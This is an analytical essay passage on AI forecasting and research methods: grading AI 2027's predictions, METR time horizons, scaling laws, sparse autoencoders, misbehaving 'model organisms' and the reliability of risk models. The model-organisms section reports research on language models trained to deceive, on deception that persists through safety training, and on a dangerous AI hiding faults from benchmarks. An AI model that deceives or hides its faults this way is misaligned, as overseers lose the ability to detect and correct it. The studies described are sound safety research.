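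The authors also plotted the leading AI company's revenue against a general index of AI ability, extended the curve, and guessed how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue is a looser proxy, since it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers. Kokotajlo found it striking that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is less impressive because he chose the inputs for all three. He said he had not worked out the results beforehand, but the authors acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously drawn towards what they already believed.

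### How fast events followed the story

A detailed story makes predictions that people can check long before its ending. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the first nine months with what had happened. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
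| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over its closest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors turned each numerical prediction into a pace, with 100 per cent meaning on schedule, and arrived at roughly 65 per cent overall. They averaged by category, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the predictions individually would have given 75 per cent, and taking the median would have given 84. They judged most of the unquantified predictions to be on schedule, including AI agents that were impressive but unreliable, though some of these predictions were easy, such as one describing training methods that companies were already using when the story came out.

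The most direct test of the timeline model was horizon growth, which ran at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 66 per cent of the pace in the faulty published graph. A critic using the graph would have called the forecast a failure, while its authors could cite the simulations and call it a success. The simulations are the fairer test of the model, but the public had seen only the graph.

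In August 2026 the forecasters revised the overall pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. They calculated that at 75 per cent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. "AI 2027" had been right about the spread of coding agents in early 2026, but wrong that China would have merged its AI companies into one national effort by the middle of the year. AI's effect on research speed lagged furthest, mainly because the forecasters had decided that its effect in early 2025 was smaller than they first thought.

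### METR's trend and the trouble with measuring it

Horizons have lately grown faster than the seven-month doubling that METR first reported. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) calculated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. METR's latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), give a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year.

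These figures allow a rough check of the April 2025 model. The best 50 per cent horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, 20 months later. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to 7 hours. Doubling every 4.5 months, the model's starting rate, would have brought it to 22 hours, or to 48 if each doubling had taken 10 per cent less time than the one before. The actual figure is close to 22 hours, though METR changed its tasks during those 20 months and this check leaves out the model's extra speed-up from AI research.

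The model's starting rate has done well. titotal had argued that forecasters should estimate the long-run trend instead of assuming that a recent burst would last. That was reasonable with 11 data points, but the burst lasted. The authors had themselves moved towards the slower trend by December 2025, when they put the doubling time at 5.5 to 6 months, but new data soon moved them back. The model's assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last has less support. By the time horizons had grown 27-fold, the doubling time should have fallen to about 2.7 months.

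METR finds AI harder to measure as it improves. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. Longer tasks are expensive to test on people, so METR has fewer of them and has often had to guess how long they would take. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon as about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. At the current rate, that range covers more than a year of progress. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low. The January forecast now looks fairly accurate, since the latest result is 27 hours, on harder tasks.

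A reanalysis suggests that the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That error is tolerable for forecasting because it shifts the date of any threshold by about four months, while the gap between Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds amounts to nearly two years at the same doubling rate. A more serious but untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong.

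Horizons may also mean less outside METR's tests, which favour tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train AI automatically on right and wrong answers. METR therefore included tasks that require judgement in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the new tests AIs designed useful, and that AIs were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By contrast, AIs usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

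Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon in the AI 2027 scenario was 111 times the one OpenAI reported for its own work and 114 times Google's. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times the reported figures. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, everyday research would trail METR's tests by about 18 months, which would delay an automated coder but not rule it out. But Naam finds that the gap grew, at least at OpenAI between June and October 2026. This is the strongest evidence so far for titotal's warning that an AI could do extremely well on METR's measure without being a superhuman coder.

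### The November 2026 reversal

Two weeks earlier, other evidence had persuaded the authors that their model's forecast was too slow. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its central estimate was that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI had probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

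Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, they had judged reality to be behind the scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive, their model had put the chance of a multiplier that high by November below 4 per cent. Kokotajlo had also put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent. Now they all thought it likely to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed progress.

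The forecasters' simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the new multiplier, the median was February 2027. They could not say with confidence why the model had missed, and warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made mistakes.

This is a large change to base mainly on one assessment of one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Outsiders therefore cannot check it. At the bottom of METR's range, there would have been much less for the model to explain. Still, the forecasters had committed to numbers in August, an outside group's estimate had contradicted those numbers by November,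 and the forecasters said so publicly within a week.

### Which criticisms and forecasts held up

titotal's most productive criticism was the backcast, which exposed the bug worth nine months and made the authors check their next model against the past. The attack on RE-Bench also succeeded, and the authors removed it. They corrected the graph and deleted one argument for superexponential growth, about the shrinking delay between training an AI and releasing it, which actually pointed the other way. titotal's doubts about task length as a measure took longer to have an effect, but by August 2026 the authors shared many of them.

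The AI 2027 forecasters rejected the central criticism of their timeline model. By December 2025 they thought they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45 per cent, and they kept adjusting their results by judgement. The evidence for superexponential growth remains mixed. Growth has sped up since 2019, as they expected, but by less than their curve required.

Lifland's record shows how hard such adjustments are to assess. In April 2025 his preferred method gave December 2028, but he moved his median to 2030 because he expected unknown errors and missing factors to cause delays more often than not. In August 2026 he was glad he had, and said he would also adjust the new model's forecast, but by less, because he and his colleagues had tested that model better. By November he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would make even the unadjusted date too late.

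If that forecast comes true, the buggy program of April 2025, with its median of August 2027, will have been closer than the repaired one, which gave November 2029. Its errors would have offset each other. The bug made AI's help with research grow too quickly in the model, but the authors now think the real effect has grown faster than their corrected models allowed.

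## When have AI researchers kept or dropped imperfect methods?

Timeline forecasters may have to wait years to learn whether they should have dropped a model. AI researchers also rely on methods they know to be flawed, but they can sometimes find out in months whether to drop one by training a network and measuring how well it performs. Researchers dropped the first popular rule for choosing the size of a language model after a test like that. Nobody has found an equally clear test for sparse autoencoders, which are used to read a network's internal activity, or for the small models that researchers train to misbehave as stand-ins for dangerous AI.

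### How large should a language model be?

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large network on a little text or a small one on a lot. The cost is roughly

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where C is the computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. On a fixed budget, doubling the size of the network halves the text.

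In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters to find the best way to divide computation between network size and the amount of training text. They concluded that, for a given amount of computation C, the best size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. A developer who followed this rule with a thousand times as much computation would make the network about 155 times as large but train it on only about 6.5 times as much text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

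Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks with up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the exponents in three ways. First, they picked out the run with the lowest error at each level of computation. Second, they fixed nine budgets, varied the size of the network within each, and fitted a parabola to find the best size. Third, they fitted a formula for the loss, which measures a network's error in predicting the next token:

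L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, and the other two terms are the errors added by too small a network and by too little text.

| Estimate | Exponent for size | Exponent for text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, best runs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, parabolas | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| The same, formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |

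With exponents of 0.50, a thousand times more computation should go into a network about 32 times larger and about 32 times more text.

The DeepMind team then tested their estimates, which implied that a network a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on four times as much text, would make better use of the same computation. They trained one, called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks, and scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher. They also compared models of the sizes that the two rules recommended for a smaller budget of 10²¹ FLOP, and the model sized by their own rule was clearly better.

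Training Chinchilla took nearly 200 times as much computation as the largest budget used for the parabolas, so the test would probably have exposed a bad extrapolation. Both sides also wanted the lowest loss for a given budget, and could measure that loss within one training run.

### Why the old rule failed, and what was wrong with the new one

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the old rule's failure to the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each training step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run and measured the loss partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short training look worse than it was.

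That explanation was plausible but mostly wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the old experiment and changed one thing at a time. It started from the original unadjusted exponent of 0.88, which the original team had lowered to 0.73 because they had processed too much text between steps.

| Change | Exponent for size |
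|---|---|
| Old set-up, reproduced | 0.86 |
| Count the computation in the network's last layer | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from zero | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate on a schedule matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each size, without that schedule | 0.52 |

The matched schedule changed the exponent by only 0.03. Leaving out the last layer mattered much more, because it understated the computation by about 10 per cent for the larger networks and about 90 per cent for the smallest. The fixed warm-up was also so long that some small networks had barely finished it when they should have stopped training.

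Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the gap to a related omission. The old rule excluded embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small network. Pearce and Song used the DeepMind formula to generate artificial training runs at the old study's sizes, then left out the same parameters. They got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, although the formula's exponent was about 0.5. Without those parameters, the true relationship is not a power law at small sizes, so the old rule had a structural error. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the curve with the wrong exponent accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation in the best size, about as much as the corrected one, so the good fit did not reveal the error.

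Developers dropped the old rule two years before anyone properly worked out why it had failed. They did not need to know why, because a test had shown that their new rule was better.

The new rule was also flawed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and refitted the formula. The published version implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, although its developers had used 20. It also gave a range for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, so narrow that establishing it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind team had averaged the prediction errors instead of adding them, so their fitting program stopped too early. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate.

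The corrected fit gave an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods, so finding the mistakes made the conclusion stronger. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that the Chinchilla study's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2 per cent, but that the 20-to-1 ratio hardly changed whichever count they used.

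The parabola method, which many companies have copied, is biased too. Czech, Xu and colleagues showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) that it can give a wrong answer even on perfect data, because the real curve is not a parabola. On data from Meta's Llama 3, the method overstated the best amount of training text by about 60 per cent. Yet following its estimate would have wasted only 6.5 per cent of the computation, worth about $1.4 million, because the loss changes little near its lowest point.

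Errors matter more when people use these formulas to forecast far ahead. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the standard one. When they extrapolated the curves to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. A formula can therefore be good enough for sizing the next model but nearly useless for predicting how much computation a model several generations later will need.

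Developers now often ignore the 20-to-1 ratio on purpose. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives several examples, including Gemma-7B, which Google trained on 6 trillion tokens, or about 860 per parameter. The ratio minimises the cost of training, but a company also pays every time somebody uses the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. According to Czech and colleagues, the largest models still often stay close to the ratio.

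Researchers have also reused part of the older work. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that the 2020 formula for the loss predicts less accurately than the 2022 formula for unfamiliar combinations of model size and amount of training text. But *Skaling* (2026) uses the 2022 formula's exponents with the 2020 formula's way of combining model size and amount of text, and this hybrid extrapolates better than the 2022 formula in most of the paper's tests.

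### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler tool

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers would like to know what these represent, but a single number often responds to several unrelated ideas. One hypothesis is that a network stores many more features than it has numbers, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small extra network that tries to recover those features:

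1. It takes a list of activations, x, which might contain 2,304 numbers.
2. An encoder converts x into a much longer list, z, of perhaps 73,728 numbers, nearly all of them zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds x by multiplying each number in z by a direction that it has learned, and adding up the results.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

(squared error in rebuilding x) + λ · (sum of the numbers in z)

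The second term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers then label each feature after reading the passages that activate it. In early SAEs, researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal language, and they later applied the method to larger models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

Users knew the method had several faults. The rebuilt activations never exactly matched the originals, weak activations often made no sense, and a specialised feature could absorb part of a broader one, so that the broader one failed to activate when it should have. Worst of all, nobody had a list of a network's true features to check the results against.

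In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' requests. They reasoned that if SAEs would be useful for ambitious tasks later, they should already help with some task today. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, using weights fitted to labelled examples. They thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar data, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidences. They used 4,046 requests for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing, including new jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards).

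The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new requests. A detector using one SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new requests. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given only the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE lost relevant information.

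SAEs did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could spot such problems too. In a post about that work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win, but that they repeatedly saw promising results from SAEs until they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

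DeepMind's team decided to work less on improving SAEs and said the field had probably invested too much in them. But the team kept using SAEs for exploratory work, such as debugging a failure that nobody understands. In December 2025 it generalized this lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which advises researchers to try simple methods first, such as asking the model or fitting a probe, and to design new ones only if those fail.

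### The case for keeping them

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the test addressed the wrong claim. In his view, it measured whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and even a perfect SAE might fail at that. Probes need labelled examples of what they detect, and Marks thought SAEs were mainly valuable when nobody can collect such examples. He and his colleagues had used SAE features to remove gender information from a classifier that wrongly relied on it, without data that isolated gender. He conceded that this result was less impressive because deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too.

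One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision rested on several other failed attempts as well as this experiment, and that if SAEs were as good as people hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". Another commenter objected that the test started from a human concept of harm, while an SAE might have found the slightly different concept represented in the network. The commenter thought a fairer test would be to predict the network's behaviour, such as whether it was about to refuse a request.

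That suggestion seems right, and it explains why this dispute lasted longer than the one over scaling laws. A probe is the better tool when researchers already know what to look for and have examples, but they can't train one to find a problem that nobody has thought of. The two sides wanted SAEs for different jobs, so no single comparison could satisfy both.

Later evidence has weakened the more ambitious hopes for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the SAEs recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the SAEs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per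 cent.

They also trained SAEs on real activations while holding some parts at or near random values. These SAEs did about as well as normal ones on the standard scores, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the interpretability of features and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the network's knowledge. This is strong evidence against the scores but weaker evidence against SAEs, because the restricted versions could still learn a good deal in their other parts.

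Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and traced much of the disagreement to differences in tasks and baselines. In one study that tried to control which language a model answered in, a simple method scored 84.5 when applied directly to the activations and 42.3 when applied to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Other researchers had used SAEs to remove information about language from a search system so that it could match documents by meaning. Lamsiyah and colleagues also stress that a feature can help control a network even if its explanation is wrong.

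### What has come after sparse autoencoders

Researchers have continued to develop SAEs, and newer designs correct some known faults. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, arrange features at several nested levels of detail, which reduces absorption. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included another new type of SAE in June.

The most direct rival to SAEs comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which adapts two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the company learned a lot from SAEs but still found their output hard to interpret. The team included Kantamneni, who had published the negative results on SAEs, and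 Marks, who had defended SAEs. AI agents with the new tool beat the baselines at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

The new method shares the old one's main weakness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. The description could still be wrong about what the activation does in the network. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, carry a similar risk. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), they may give plausible explanations that come from their own knowledge of language rather than from the network under study.

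### Small models that misbehave on purpose

The test with the AI agents was informative because the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model. Knowing the fault in advance is one of the main reasons to train small models to misbehave. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. A team that has put a fault into a model can check whether a detection method finds it. The team can also test a fix on a model too weak to do much damage, before a more capable AI develops the same fault by itself.

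In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively in certain conditions and found that ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Although the deception was artificial, this result was enough to refute the idea that such training always works.

It is harder to argue the other way, that a method that works on a stand-in would also work on a dangerous AI. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that narrow training leaves strong traces in a model's activations, which reveal what the training was about even while the model reads unrelated text. A detection method could do well on the stand-in by picking up these traces, then fail on an AI that had become deceptive in some other way. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the traces, so this flaw can be at least partly fixed. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warned more generally in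 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that findings from small networks may not carry over to large ones.

Later work has added to the first worry. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), Szablewski and colleagues found that results about a stand-in's internal workings depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained it. If two ways of training in the same misbehaviour give different results, a finding from one may be weak evidence about an AI that nobody trained to misbehave. The paper recommends judging a stand-in on several criteria at once, including how natural its activations and written reasoning are.

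Some stand-ins do not misbehave reliably. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a plan to study five kinds of stand-in. One was supposed to pick up a preference from another model's output, but fewer than a fifth of the 25 training runs produced a measurable effect, so the researchers left that kind out. They also excluded runs of the other four kinds in which the misbehaviour had not taken hold. This was reasonable, because they wanted to know whether further training made misbehaviour worse. But their results therefore describe faults that are easy to train in, and a fault that appears only rarely might respond differently to further training.

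*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets minimum conditions for using a stand-in model. One is that the tests must include the subject on which the model learned to misbehave. A model trained on extreme sports failed this condition because none of the test questions were about sports. If it had behaved worse on another subject, nobody could have told whether its particular fault was responsible or all its answers had shifted.

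The best recent evidence about model size is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In the study, AI agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The methods had to preserve the models' general abilities. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures and beat ideas from experienced researchers. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

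The improvements also held on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. This is evidence that they transfer, and the jump in size is about the same as the one from DeepMind's largest test network to Chinchilla. But DeepMind based its prediction on a trend across networks that differed in size by a factor of more than 200. The Llama 3 family runs from 8 to 405 billion parameters, a factor of about 50, so improvements that hold at 4.7 times the size may not hold across a range that wide.

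Chen and colleagues also chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure, so the agents could track their progress. A dangerous AI might hide its fault from such a benchmark. Hubinger and colleagues had found that deceptive behaviour was most persistent through safety training in their largest models, so fixes may also be harder to transfer to larger models. To test a stand-in as directly as DeepMind tested its scaling law, researchers would have to try the same fix on a much larger model whose fault arose on its own, and compare the results.

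## Can a safety judgement rest on a flawed risk model?

DeepMind could check its scaling rule by training one more network. Nobody can run a similar test of a claim that a disaster is very unlikely, because a counterexample would be the disaster. People still have to decide whether to run a reactor or release an AI, and they often rely on a calculation that may contain a mistake nobody has noticed.

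### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full chance is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

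Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and that the risk in that case is one in ten thousand. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The total is one in ten million, about a hundred times the report's figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would lower the total by only about 1 per cent, whereas a check of the argument that halved the chance of its being unsound would lower the total by almost half.

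The correction matters only when the reported probability is tiny. A reported risk of 10 per cent would hardly change. Doubt can also lower an estimate if the reported risk was close to 100 per cent.

Some people object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without any plausible mechanism, holding the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. This reply doesn't apply to a machine whose builders can describe how it might go wrong.

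### Where the numbers could come from

To judge how likely an argument is to be unsound, Ord and colleagues looked at how often experts make mistakes elsewhere. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Based on these rates, Ord and colleagues thought it was reasonable to assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip in each simple calculation.

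These figures come from medicine, and physicists may be more careful. But small error rates add up in a long argument. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the chance of one kind of catastrophe below 2 in a billion per year after about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. The case had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate was still extremely low, so the flaw did not matter.

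The other number, the risk if the argument is unsound, is much harder to estimate, because people have only what they would have believed if nobody had made the argument. In the worked example, raising this risk from one in 10,000 to one in 100 raises the total to one in 100,000, and lowering it to one in a million lowers the total to one in 500 million. So the formula gives a good reason to distrust the figure of one in a billion, but it doesn't give a reliable replacement.

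*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking about the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would produce a dangerous black hole, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is nearly reliable enough to support that number. The analysis he published with Steven Giddings is more convincing, and it contains no probabilities. Mangano and Giddings argue that any black holes would evaporate, and that any that didn't would keep an electric charge, which would make cosmic rays a good test of the danger. Finally, they argue that even stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

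Each argument is there in case the previous one fails. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. American nuclear regulators learned how much this figure depends on the flaws being independent.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had tried to calculate the risk from nuclear power stations that had never had a major accident. They started with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and listed what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. Then they worked backwards from each system's failure to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it. They had failure records for many of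 these parts, so they could multiply the probabilities along each path.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its executive summary went much further and compared nuclear power with other dangers. It put the yearly chance of an accident among 100 reactors killing at least 1,000 people at one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

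Multiplying failure probabilities only works if the failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of the failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a technician who set both up wrongly, they will fail together about one time in 1,000. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks, and the fire damaged the cables of several safety systems at once.

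The commission asked a group under physicist Harold Lewis to review the study, and it reported in 1978. The group praised the method as an advance and wanted regulators to use it more. It could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the error bounds were "greatly understated". This was partly because the data were poor and it was difficult to allow for human behaviour and failures with a shared cause. The group also thought the executive summary described the study badly.

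In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Its staff could still use the method where the data were good enough.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 to 500 reactor-years by then, so the study's rate implied only about a 2 per cent chance of a core melt in that time. One accident can't prove the rate was wrong, but it fits a higher rate better.

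The accident also made the study look better in one respect. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, while Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. Someone who ignored the study's risk totals and used only its ranking of dangers would have focused on the kinds of failure that led to the accident.

Regulators came back to the method during the 1980s. In 1990 the commission published a new study of five plants, with wide uncertainty ranges based partly on the judgement of expert panels. A 1995 policy statement encouraged using probabilities throughout nuclear regulation, but as a supplement to the older engineering rules, which require several layers of protection whatever the calculated risk. This seems the right lesson. Missing causes affect a calculation of total risk much more than they affect a comparison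 of two designs or a search for the weakest part of one, because many of the same omissions affect both sides of a comparison.

### Training computation as a proxy for danger

AI regulators have no records of failed parts. Instead, several laws use the amount of computation used to train an AI as a proxy for risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations and place extra safety duties on developers of such models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk".

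Training computation is a practical proxy for danger. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before starting it, whereas nobody can test an AI's abilities until it exists. The figure is fairly easy to audit, and very few companies can afford to exceed the threshold, so small developers and universities are spared the paperwork. The scaling laws also gave regulators a reason to expect that more computation would mean more ability. A threshold doesn't have to measure danger accurately if regulators only use it to choose which AIs to examine more closely.

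It does have to catch the AIs that need examining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early on that these laws assume AI improves mainly through larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already improving AI in other ways, such as letting it reason for longer before answering.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 scaling-law study, disclosed that the company had used less than 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan also thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even if it put no limits on its own research.

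Better algorithms explain most of this. If they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, as Epoch AI estimates, then an AI that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would take only about 4 × 10²⁴ in late 2026. The AIs that fall below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, but at that rate, a tenfold cut offsets only about two years of progress.

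backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worried about what the disclosure meant for proposed international agreements, which would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a dangerous AI takes less computation than people assumed, a secret project is easier to hide. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said only "most" of its models, so the strongest ones may well be above the line. Nesov guessed that matching an early version of Claude Fable, one of those strongest models, would still take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest methods.

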